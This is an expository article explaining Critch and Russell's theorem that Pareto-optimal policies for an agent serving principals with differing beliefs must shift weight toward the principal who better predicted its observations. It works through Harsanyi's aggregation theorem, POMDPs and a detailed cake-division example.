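# Pareto-optimal policies for parties with different beliefs: why influence shifts toward the better predictor

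## One agent acting for several parties

People often share an agent, as when a trustee manages money for several heirs. The heirs may want different things, and they may also disagree about how the world works, for instance about which investments will pay. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) proved a result about parties who choose the agent's policy in advance. If the policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would let one party expect a better outcome without making another expect a worse one, the agent must give growing influence to whichever party better predicted what the agent then observes.

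One of Critch's examples is a couple who buy a household robot and give it conflicting commands. (His larger concern was two nations deciding whether to share one powerful AI system or race to build their own.) Suppose that one owner, Alice, cares only about the vegetable garden, that the other, Bob, cares only about the state of the house, and that the robot rarely has time for both. Alice expects rain on 60% of summer days and Bob on 20%, so they disagree about which jobs will turn out to be worth doing.

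The robot acts on behalf of Alice and Bob, its principals, who each have their own beliefs and their own utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for a principal, so that the principal prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to build a utility function from choices between lotteries. Suppose the worst garden has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If Alice is indifferent between a middling garden for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best garden and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling garden has utility 0.7 for her. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so 0.7 for Alice is not yet comparable with 0.7 for Bob.

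A principal's prior is the set of probabilities they assign before the agent observes anything. The agent's policy is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of observations and actions. Alice and Bob settle on a policy in the shop before the summer begins, so they judge it ex ante (before the robot has observed anything). Either of them may think worse of it by August.

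A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal and worse for none, judged by each principal's expected utility under its own beliefs. If policy X has expected utility 0.5 for both Alice and Bob, and policy Y has 0.6 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, then X is not Pareto-optimal. Y and a policy with 0.8 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob might both be Pareto-optimal, and the criterion does not rank them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, uses this definition. Critch's first version used a slightly weaker condition, under which a policy fails only if some alternative is better for both principals. The two definitions differ only over policies that maximise one principal's expected utility and disregard the other's.

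In a December 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch gave a practical reason for the owners to insist on Pareto optimality. Each side in a negotiation has a fallback, such as buying its own robot. If a plan could be made better for Bob without making it worse for Alice, it may needlessly leave Bob worse off than his fallback would. Bob then walks away, and both lose a deal they could have had. Critch said he expected bad outcomes from the dynamics the result describes, and he did not present it as a moral ideal. He treated fairness as a separate aim that may conflict with getting everyone to sign.

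### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

For principals who share their probabilities, the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, had already found the form that a group's choices must take. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises. Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility. The group, or whoever chooses for it, also ranks lotteries by expected utility. And the group respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries then so is the group, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second then the group prefers the first. It follows that the group's utility function W is a weighted sum of the individual ones. For two people,

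W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + b,

where w₁ and w₂ are positive constants and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Harsanyi's 1955 version used only the premise about indifference, which yields the same formula but allows weights of either sign.

It is surprising that such weak assumptions force the group to add its members' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example about gifts of fruit, and the same steps work for the robot. Let Alice's utility run from 0 for a neglected garden to 1 for a perfect one, and Bob's from 0 for a neglected house to 1 for a perfect one. Let the group's utility be 0 when both are neglected and 1 when both are perfect. Suppose an outcome has a middling garden, which Alice rates at a, and a middling house, which Bob rates at s. We want to find the group's utility x for this outcome.

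Suppose a fair coin decides the outcome of two lotteries. In the first, heads gives the middling garden and the middling house, and tails gives neglect of both. In the second, heads gives the middling garden with a neglected house, and tails gives the middling house with a neglected garden. Both lotteries give Alice an even chance of her middling garden and Bob an even chance of his middling house. Alice and Bob are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too, and x must equal the sum of the group's utilities for the two one-sided outcomes. When the house is sure to be neglected, only Alice has a stake, so the group must follow her ranking. Its utility for the middling garden with a neglected house is therefore a times w₁, where w₁ is its utility for a perfect garden with a neglected house. By the same reasoning, its utility for the middling house with a neglected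 garden is s times w₂, where w₂ is its utility for a perfect house with a neglected garden. Adding the two gives x = w₁a + w₂s.

This derivation assumes that any outcome for Alice can occur with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he made it explicit only in 1992. Others have since proved the theorem without it, but the weights may then not be unique.

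The weights determine how much a gain to Alice counts against a loss to Bob. Suppose a day in the garden would raise Alice's expected utility by 0.3 and lower Bob's by 0.2. With weights of ½ each, the robot gardens. With ⅓ for Alice and ⅔ for Bob, the gain counts for 0.1 and the loss for about 0.13, so the robot stays indoors. The theorem does not determine which weights to use. Mongin and Pivato point out that Harsanyi acknowledged this in 1955, when he allowed that each observer might bring a different set of weights. Equal weights do not amount to equal treatment, because doubling all of Alice's utilities and halving her weight leaves every decision unchanged. In a negotiation over a shared agent, the principals would bargain over the weights. Once they agree, the weights stay fixed, and the robot's observations change only its estimate of what each job will achieve.

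Shared probabilities entered the derivation with the fair coin. Replace the coin with a question on which the owners disagree, and let "rain tomorrow" stand in for heads. Bob puts rain at 20%, so the first lottery gives him a 20% chance of the middling house and the second gives him an 80% chance. He is no longer indifferent, and the argument stops there. The algebra in Mongin and Pivato locates the same point in general. Let q be the probability of rain that everyone shares. The group's expected utility is then

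q × (w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ if it rains) + (1 − q) × (w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ if it stays dry).

Each probability can be factored out because Alice and Bob assign it the same value. If Alice assigns q₁ and Bob assigns q₂, the expression becomes four products with no shared probability to factor out. Mongin and others have proved impossibility theorems for groups whose members disagree about probabilities.

Harsanyi's premises do not mention this agreement, because his framework includes the probabilities in the description of a lottery. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call the assumption rather restrictive, since much disagreement in a society comes from different beliefs about how to reach shared goals. Critch similarly told Filan that the theorem assumes everyone has access to the facts, when people have only beliefs and ways of improving them.

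### Updating beliefs and acting on them

A household robot acts many times over a summer and learns as it goes, so the model needs an account of learning. The standard one is Bayes' rule. In its simplest form it compares two hypotheses by their odds, the ratio of their probabilities:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the actual observations if that hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. For example, a neighbour might be unsure whether the summer is wet, with rain on 60% of days, or dry, with rain on 20%. She starts at 25% for wet and 75% for dry, or odds of 1 to 3. If it rains, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 3, or 50% each. A second rainy day makes them 3 to 1, or 75% for wet. A day without rain would instead halve the odds, because its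 likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = ½.

Computer scientists use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, to model an agent that has to act while it learns. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike and its wheels sometimes slip. Their smallest example has four cells in a row, of which the third is the goal and the other three look the same. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a robot that tries to move past the end of the row stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three cells that look the same. If it moves east once and doesn't see the goal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 10% for the first cell, 45% for the second and 45% for the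 fourth. After a second such move, the probability of the fourth cell rises to about 74%. The latest observation is the same after both moves, so a robot without memory could not distinguish the two situations.

Critch and Russell represent each principal j by a POMDP with seven parts, Dⱼ = (Sⱼ, A, Tⱼ, Uⱼ, O, Ωⱼ, n):

- Sⱼ is the set of states that the world could be in, according to principal j.
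- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- Tⱼ gives the transition probabilities Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ): how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action.
- Uⱼ is the principal's utility function, which assigns a number to a whole sequence of states.
- O is the set of observations that the agent could make.
- Ωⱼ gives the observation probabilities Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ): how likely each observation is in each state.
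- n is the horizon, the number of time steps.

A, O and n have no subscript because the principals must agree on them. Otherwise a policy written for one POMDP would make no sense in the other. Everything else may differ. Alice's states might include a blocked drain that has never occurred to Bob. Together with the probabilities of the first state, Sⱼ, Tⱼ and Ωⱼ make up the principal's world model: its probabilities for what will happen and what the agent will observe, given the agent's actions. If hᵢ is the history of observations and actions up to step i, and π(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the policy π then gives to action aᵢ, principal j's probability for a complete course of events is

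Pⱼ(s₁) × the product over all steps i of Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) × π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

Only the factor π is the same for both principals, so Alice and Bob expect different summers under the same policy. Each principal's expected utility for the policy, Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π], weights the utility of each sequence of states by that principal's own probability of that sequence.

### What the principals know about each other

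Critch and Russell also assume that the principals fix the policy before the agent starts and do not interfere afterwards. This is a simplification, and they leave the case of principals who keep some control to future work. They assume that the policy has full memory, so any action may depend on everything the agent has observed and done. Finally, they assume that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's priors. This means that Alice knows Bob's prior, Bob knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows that, and so on without end.

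Critch and Russell call the assumption about priors critical. When people discover they disagree, their views usually move somewhat closer, because each person's opinion is evidence for the other. The model starts after this has happened, when each principal knows what the other believes and neither wants to revise further.

A well-known theorem seems to rule out such lasting disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the outset. Each person privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at ⅔, and the other sees tails and puts it at ⅓. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw,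 and both move to ½.

The proof depends on the common prior. Within the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people, any private information the first person might have received would have led to the same probability, q₁, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The prior probability given that event is an average of these identical numbers, so it is also q₁. By the same argument, it is q₂ for the second person. A common prior gives only one probability for both people, so q₁ = q₂. If their priors differ, these conditional probabilities can differ too, and the two people can keep disagreeing however long they talk.

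Researchers disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. Aumann reports Harsanyi's view that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. If so, the principals in Critch's model would no longer disagree once they had pooled what they knew. Aumann thought that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, though he added that each may suspect the other of biased reasoning. Critch told Filan that a common prior is extremely unrealistic for humans. If a person has anything like a prior, it dates from before they had met many other people, and it varies with genes and culture.

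In the same interview, Critch doubted that people ever reach full common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people may trace a disagreement about privacy to different forecasts of whether users will end up distressed, without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In his experience, more discussion always reveals some further confusion or difference in information. This doubt applies to his own theorem as much as to Aumann's, because both require common knowledge. He also said that people are not Bayesian agents, since they change their minds just by thinking, without new observations. The model is therefore best read as an idealisation, though its central feature, a disagreement that outlasts discussion, is common.

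Suppose Alice and Bob have shared what they know, and she still says 60% where he says 20%. They have to give the robot its policy today, and neither wants to pass up a change that would help one of them without hurting the other. What must a Pareto-optimal policy look like when their priors differ?

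## Why fixed weights fail when beliefs differ

Harsanyi's weighted sum can be extended to owners with different beliefs by using each owner's beliefs to calculate that owner's expected utility. Whenever the robot had to act, it would update Alice's and Bob's beliefs on everything it had observed, estimate how good each action was for Alice by her beliefs and for Bob by his, and take the action with the highest weighted total. Critch and Russell give a small example in which Alice and Bob can both expect to do better under a different policy.

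In the example, the robot can give a whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each owner assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole one, so the first half is worth twice as much as the second. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They choose the policy before anyone sees the cake, and the robot sees the colour before it acts.

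Always halving the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, they expect

Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Bob: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.

Both parties prefer this bet on the colour to an even split. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) explain in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that a policy that favours one party or the other depending on what the robot observes can appeal to both, because each judges it in advance by their own beliefs.

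### No fixed weighting gives both of them 27

Let r be Alice's fixed weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the colour, it knows exactly what each action is worth to each owner, and the weighted totals are

- 30r for giving Alice the whole cake,
- 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20 for halving it,
- 30(1 − r) for giving Bob the whole cake.

The colour does not appear in any of these totals. A robot with fixed weights therefore treats red and green cakes alike, unless two actions tie for the highest total. In that case it could let the colour decide between them, and the proof has to rule out that this would be enough to carry out the bet. Critch and Russell go through the possible values of r:

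- **r below 1/3.** Giving Bob the whole cake scores more than 20 and is the best action for either colour. Alice expects 0.
- **r equal to 1/3.** Halving and giving Bob everything tie at 20, while giving Alice everything scores 10. The robot may choose either of the tied actions, or randomise between them, and it may do so differently for red and for green. Alice still never gets more than half the cake, so she expects at most 20, and she expects that much only if the robot always halves. (Critch and Russell write that she reaches 20 when Bob always gets everything, a slip that does not affect the result.)
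- **r between 1/3 and 2/3.** Halving scores highest, and both expect 20.
- **r equal to 2/3.** Halving now ties with giving Alice everything, so Bob expects at most 20.
- **r above 2/3.** Alice always gets the whole cake, and Bob expects 0.

In every case at least one owner expects 20 or less, so no fixed weighting gives both of them 27.

The robot could carry out the bet only if "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" tied for the highest score. They tie only when r is ½, where each scores 15 and halving the cake scores more. The example therefore depends on half a cake being worth more than 15. If it were worth exactly 15, all three actions would tie at r = ½, and a robot with nominally fixed weights could settle the bet through its tie-breaking rule.

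Drawing r at random at the start would not help either. Under any fixed weighting, Alice's and Bob's expectations sum to at most 47. The sum reaches 47 at r = 1/3, when the policy halves a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. Alice then expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 and Bob expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. Randomizing over r only averages sums of 47 or less, so it cannot reach the 54 needed to give each of them an expectation of 27.

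### The whole frontier

The bet is only one of the Pareto-optimal policies. We can find the others by starting with the policies that involve no randomness. There are nine of these, because the robot has three possible actions for each of two colours. The last column gives the expectations Alice and Bob would have if they both thought red and green equally likely.

| If red | If green | Alice and Bob expect, by their own beliefs | Alice and Bob expect, if both believe 50:50 |
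| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| half each | all to Bob | 18, 29 | 10, 25 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27, 27 | 15, 15 |
| all to Alice | half each | 29, 18 | 25, 10 |
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| half each | half each | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| all to Bob | half each | 2, 21 | 10, 25 |
| half each | all to Alice | 21, 2 | 25, 10 |
| all to Bob | all to Alice | 3, 3 | 15, 15 |

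With their actual beliefs, the first five policies are the corners of the frontier. If Bob starts with everything, the concession he expects to lose least from is half of a red cake, because he thinks a red cake unlikely. He expects to lose only 0.1 × 10 = 1, while Alice expects to gain 0.9 × 20 = 18, which takes them from (0, 30) to (18, 29). If he also gives up the other half of a red cake, he expects to lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 and she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 = 9, which takes them to (27, 27). After that, Bob can only concede part of a green cake, which he expects to see. Conceding the first half leaves him 9 worse off and her 2 better off, and conceding the second leaves him 18 worse off and her 1 better off. If he had started by conceding half of a green cake, they would have reached (2, 21), which is worse for both than (18, 29).

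The robot can also choose between policies at random before it sees the cake. If it tosses a fair coin between the policies at (18, 29) and (27, 27), Alice expects 22.5 and Bob 28, the averages of the two pairs. Other odds give the other points on the line between them. The frontier therefore consists of the five corners and the four lines that join neighbouring corners. If the owners' alternative to a deal were a cake cut in half, they would have a lot to bargain over, because Bob could expect as much as 28.6 while Alice kept her 20, or the reverse.

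Each corner is the best policy for some range of starting weights. Let w be Alice's starting weight and 1 − w Bob's, and choose the whole policy, before anyone sees the cake, to maximise

w × (Alice's expected utility) + (1 − w) × (Bob's expected utility).

Bob's first concession raises this sum if 18w > 1 − w, or w > 1/19. The second raises it if 9w > 2(1 − w), so the next switch is at w = 2/11. By symmetry, the other two switches are at w = 9/11 and w = 18/19.

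| Alice's starting weight w | Best policy | Alice and Bob expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1/19 (about 5%) | all to Bob | 0, 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 (about 18%) | halve a red cake, green to Bob | 18, 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 (about 82%) | red to Alice, green to Bob | 27, 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 (about 95%) | red to Alice, halve a green cake | 29, 18 |
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | 30, 0 |

When w is exactly at one of the switching points, the two neighbouring corners tie, along with every point on the line between them.

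The bet maximises a weighted sum even though no fixed weighting could produce it, because the robot applies the two kinds of weights at different times. With r = ½, the robot sees a red cake and then weighs the owners' utilities equally. By then both owners' updated beliefs put red at 100%, so the robot's calculation no longer reflects that Alice expected red and Bob did not. With w = ½, the weights apply to the expectations that the owners form in advance. Alice's utility from a red cake then has a weight of ½ × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's has a weight of ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot must therefore give Alice nine times Bob's weight when the cake is red, and Bob nine times Alice's when it is green. Critch's theorem extends this pattern to any sequence of observations.

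If both owners thought red and green equally likely, each colour would count as much towards Alice's expected utility as towards Bob's, and it would not matter when the robot applied the weights. The frontier would have only three corners, (0, 30), (20, 20) and (30, 0), and the best policy would change at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3, the same values at which the robot with fixed weights changes its behaviour. The bet on the colour would give each owner 15, less than the 20 each gets from halving. The frontier would be the same for any other shared probability of red, because each policy's pair of expectations would be an average of the three outcomes, with the same probabilities for both owners, and no such average lies beyond the lines that join those outcomes.

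Fixed weights sometimes produce a Pareto-optimal policy. If r is below 1/3, Bob gets the cake whatever its colour, which puts the owners at (0, 30), a corner of the frontier. At r = 1/3, a robot that breaks ties by colour can reach (18, 29), which is also on the frontier. But any r between 1/3 and 2/3, where two owners of roughly equal bargaining power would probably settle, leaves them at (20, 20) when they could have had (27, 27).

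### Why the colour has to matter

If either Alice or Bob owned the robot alone, the colour of the cake wouldn't affect any of their decisions, because each would want the whole cake whether it was red or green. But under the policy that gives both 27, the colour determines who eats. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither party would base any important decision on the year, but the person holding the stakes has to know it to pay the winner. The owners could also disagree only about the robot's sensors. In Critch's first version of the example, they agree on what is in the room but not on whether the sensors will register a red or a green tint.

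Because the robot can divide the cake in only three ways, a small disagreement is not enough to make the bet better than halving for both owners. If each owner were 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and halving would be Pareto-optimal. Both owners gain from the bet only if each is more than two-thirds sure. With finer slices, any disagreement is enough. Suppose that Alice is 51% sure of red and Bob 51% sure of green, and that each starts with half the cake. They could agree to move a crumb from Bob to Alice if the cake is red and from Alice to Bob if it is green. For a small enough crumb, gaining it adds almost as much utility as losing it takes away, so each owner expects to benefit from a bet they think they are 51% likely to win.

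*Sharing Beliefs* (Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues, 1999) gives the general result for people who divide a total that is the same in every state of the world. It assumes that they maximise expected utility and are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. An arrangement that gives everyone a certain share is then Pareto-optimal if and only if they all assign the same probabilities to the states. The crumb example illustrates why disagreement leads to betting. If people agree on the probabilities, they can replace any bet by giving each person, for certain, their average share under the bet. These averages add up to the total, and everyone who faced a risk prefers the certain share.

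Billot and colleagues found this result puzzling, because people disagree about many things but bet on few of them. They took this as evidence that people often have no single probability for an event. In their alternative model, a cautious person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility within that range. Such people agree on shares that do not depend on the outcome, as long as their ranges have at least one value in common. If Alice put the chance of red anywhere from 40% to 90%, and Bob put it anywhere from 10% to 60%, betting on the colour would be worth only 0.4 × 30 = 12 to each of them, and they would halve the cake instead. The case against fixed weights is therefore strongest for principals who hold a single probability for each event and are willing to act on it, as Critch's model assumes.

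Bets can also arise without differing beliefs when people depart from expected utility. *Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) shows that in a group that agrees on all the probabilities, one person who gives too much weight to extreme gains and losses can make betting Pareto-optimal.

### Where the extra seven comes from

The robot hands out one cake under either policy. Under the bet, one owner gets 30 and the other gets 0, whatever the colour. The rise from 20 to 27 exists only in the owners' expectations, which rest on probabilities that cannot both be right. A neighbour who gave red a probability of p would value the bet at 30p for Alice and 30(1 − p) for Bob. These add up to 30, so the neighbour would expect at least one owner to get no more than 15, which is less than the 20 that owner would get from half a cake.

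In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) make the same observation about two people who each bet a dollar on the future price of oil: no single belief about the price would let both expect to gain. Gilboa et al. therefore doubt that such a bet should count as an improvement.

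## The theorem and its proof

In the cake example, a robot that gave the owners equal weight before seeing the cake had to give nine times as much weight afterwards to the owner who had expected its colour. Critch's theorem states the general rule. Let h be a history, meaning everything the robot has observed so far and every action it has taken. Let Lⱼ(h) be principal j's likelihood, the probability that j's world model gave to those observations if the robot took those actions. Then a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and together equal to 1, such that after every history h the robot chooses the action α that maximises

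w₁ × L₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ × L₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, α].

Here E₁[U₁ | h, α] is Alice's expected utility, under her own beliefs updated on h, if the robot does α now and follows the rest of its policy afterwards. If the robot randomises, α stands for the probabilities it gives to each action. The "if and only if" needs two small corrections, which don't change the main idea. Critch describes the result as mathematically unsophisticated, and the proof needs only some geometry, Bayes' rule and a standard fact about planning.

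### Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum

Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. As in the cake example, the robot can attain any point on the line segment between two attainable points by tossing a coin at the start to choose between their policies, provided that the owners agree on the coin's odds and the coin affects nothing else. The set of attainable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

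The attainable set is also a polygon. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that involve no randomness. A robot that randomises as it goes could toss all its coins in advance, one for every history it might meet, which amounts to picking a deterministic policy at random. Every attainable point is therefore a weighted average of the deterministic policies' points. In the cake example, the nine deterministic policies give a hexagon, whose corners are the five corners of the frontier and the point (3, 3). *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves a similar fact about agents that have several goals but only one model of the world. The argument still holds when the owners' beliefs differ, because the averaging works separately for each owner.

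Let P be any Pareto-optimal point. The points that are better than P for both owners fill the quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them is attainable. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, and here the line must pass through P. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant. Its equation is therefore w₁x + w₂y = c, where neither weight is negative and we can scale them to add up to 1. Every attainable point lies on this line or on the side away from the quadrant, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than P. For example, weights of 0.1 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob work for the corner (18, 29), giving it a weighted sum of 27.9, compared with 27 for each of its neighbours, (0, 30) and (27, 27).

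This step can fail if the robot cannot toss a coin. Suppose it had only three policies, worth (0, 30), (14, 14) and (30, 0) to its two owners. The policy worth (14, 14) would be Pareto-optimal, since each alternative is worse for one owner. But no weights would select it, because with weights that sum to 1 it scores 14 and one of the other two scores at least 15. If the robot can toss a fair coin between those two, each owner can expect 15, and (14, 14) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

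Conversely, if both weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. A change that helped one owner without hurting the other would raise the sum, which is impossible because the sum is already at its maximum.

### One decision problem with a hidden coin

The weighted sum combines two expectations that rest on different probabilities, so it does not yet look like the goal of an ordinary agent with one set of beliefs. Critch makes it into one by inventing a third POMDP, the mixture. Before anything else happens, a hidden coin B comes up 1 with probability w₁ or 2 with probability w₂. If it comes up 1, the world works as Alice's model describes and the robot's score is Alice's utility. If it comes up 2, the world works as Bob's model describes and the score is Bob's utility. The robot never sees the coin. Its expected score is

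P(B = 1) × E[score | B = 1] + P(B = 2) × E[score | B = 2] = w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

which is the weighted sum again. A policy therefore maximises the weighted sum exactly when it is optimal for the mixture. Neither owner has to believe in the coin, which is a device for the proof, though Critch also discusses what it would mean to treat B as a fact about which values are correct.

The coin ties each owner's utility function to that owner's beliefs. At equal weights, the mixture for the cake has four possibilities: Alice's utility counts and the cake is red (45%), Alice's counts and it is green (5%), Bob's counts and it is red (5%), or Bob's counts and it is green (45%). If the cake turns out red, there is a 90% chance that only Alice's utility counts, so the robot should give her the cake. A mediator who averaged the owners' beliefs and utilities separately would treat both colours alike and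 cut the cake in half.

Desai and colleagues point out that the mixture generalises a familiar way of handling uncertainty about the environment. An agent that does not know which of several environments it is in can treat the environment's identity as a hidden part of the state, and learn about it the way it learns about the rest of the state. In the mixture, this hidden part also determines the agent's objective.

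The formal definition in both 2017 papers contains a slip. It multiplies the probability of each observation by the probability of the coin's result, although the probability of the first state already includes that factor. Read literally, the definition would apply the weights again at every step, and with a fair coin the probabilities of red and green in Alice's world would add to only ½. Desai et al. define the mixture without the extra factor, and the proof uses that definition.

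### Working backwards from the last step

An optimal policy for a POMDP obeys the mathematician Richard Bellman's 1957 principle that, whatever has happened so far, the remaining choices should be the best ones for the resulting situation. We can therefore find an optimal policy by working backwards. We first choose the best final action for every possible history, then the best second-to-last action given those final ones, and so on to the start. Textbook versions usually assume that utility is the sum of rewards from each step. Critch and Russell note that their version does not need this assumption, so Alice's utility can depend on the whole course of the summer.

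In the mixture, the robot does not know how the coin landed. After history h, it should choose the action α that maximises the average over the two cases,

P(B = 1 | h) × E₁[U₁ | h, α] + P(B = 2 | h) × E₂[U₂ | h, α].

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities:

P(B = j | h) = wⱼLⱼ(h) / (w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h)).

The denominator is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change which action is best. The remaining expression is the formula in the theorem, which completes the proof.

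If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights change from 0.5 : 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.1, which rescales to 0.9 : 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. Other starting weights lead to other policies.

| Starting weights, Alice : Bob | After red | After green | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
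| 0.5 : 0.5 | 0.9 : 0.1 | 0.1 : 0.9 | red to Alice, green to Bob |
| 0.1 : 0.9 | 0.5 : 0.5 | 0.01 : 0.99 | halves a red cake, green to Bob |
| 0.02 : 0.98 | 0.16 : 0.84 | 0.002 : 0.998 | all to Bob |

Once the robot has seen the colour, it behaves like a robot with fixed weights, whose decision changes when Alice's weight passes 1/3 and 2/3. This explains the switching points in the earlier table of starting weights. A weight of 1/3 means odds of 1 to 2. Since red multiplies Alice's odds by nine, her starting odds must be 1 to 18, a weight of 1/19. To reach a weight of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, her starting odds must be 2 to 9, a weight of 2/11.

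To apply the formula to the gardening example, suppose again that a day of gardening would raise Alice's expected utility by 0.3 and lower Bob's by 0.2, and that the weights are ⅓ for her and ⅔ for him. The weighted loss is larger than the weighted gain, so the robot stays indoors. Then it rains, which Alice had thought 60% likely and Bob 20%. The new weights are in the ratio ⅓ × 0.6 to ⅔ × 0.2, or 60% for Alice and 40% for Bob. If gardening would still bring the same gain and loss, the weighted gain is now 0.18 and the weighted loss 0.08, so the robot goes out to garden. If the day had been dry, Alice's weight would have fallen to 20%.

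The robot therefore judges each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs. If Alice thinks that talking to tomatoes makes them grow and Bob thinks it is nonsense, the robot uses Alice's view to work out what talking to them would do for her. It also multiplies each owner's weight by that owner's likelihood. A robot with fixed weights correctly uses each owner's beliefs to judge that owner's interests, but it leaves out the likelihoods.

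The mixture also gives the robot a reason to investigate what the owners disagree about. Suppose it has to turn on a light to see the colour of the cake. Neither owner, acting alone, would give up any utility to learn the colour. But with equal weights, the robot should turn on the light as long as doing so reduces each owner's utility by less than 7 units, the difference between what they expect from the bet and from an even split.

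### Why the robot's own actions do not count as evidence

In full, the likelihood is Lⱼ(h) = Pⱼ(observations | do(actions)). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and means we suppose the robot takes the actions, without treating them as evidence about anything else. We calculate the likelihood by taking the formula for principal j's probability of a complete course of events, removing the factors π(aᵢ | hᵢ), and summing over all the state sequences that could have occurred. Critch notes that this gives the probability of the observations under a policy that takes those actions whatever happens.

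*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong otherwise. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. Someone builds a statistical model of the expert's behaviour and uses it to control an agent that does not know where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of ½, so the agent picks one at random. If the agent treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. If it treats the choice as an intervention, its probability that the prize is there correctly stays at ½.

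In Critch's model, ordinary conditioning would give the same relative weights as the "do" after any history the robot can reach. Both owners know the policy, and the robot cannot see the coin, so they assign the same probability to each of its actions and these probabilities cancel. The "do" would matter if the owners' models also included predictions about the robot. Suppose Alice expected robots to prefer gardening and Bob expected them to prefer cleaning. If an hour in the garden counted as evidence for Alice's model, it would raise her weight, which would send the robot back to the garden and raise her weight again. The "do" also helps in the proof because it gives a likelihood to histories containing actions the policy never takes.

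*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) uses the same updating formula for an agent that is unsure which of several models fits its situation. The agent multiplies each model's prior probability by the probabilities that the model gave to the observations, and treats its past actions as interventions. It then chooses its next action at random, using an average of the models' recommended probabilities, whereas the robot in Critch's theorem maximises expected utility.

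### Owners who agree, and more than two owners

If Alice and Bob share all their beliefs, their likelihoods are equal after every history. The common factor drops out of the formula, both expectations use the same probabilities, and the robot maximises

E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | h, α].

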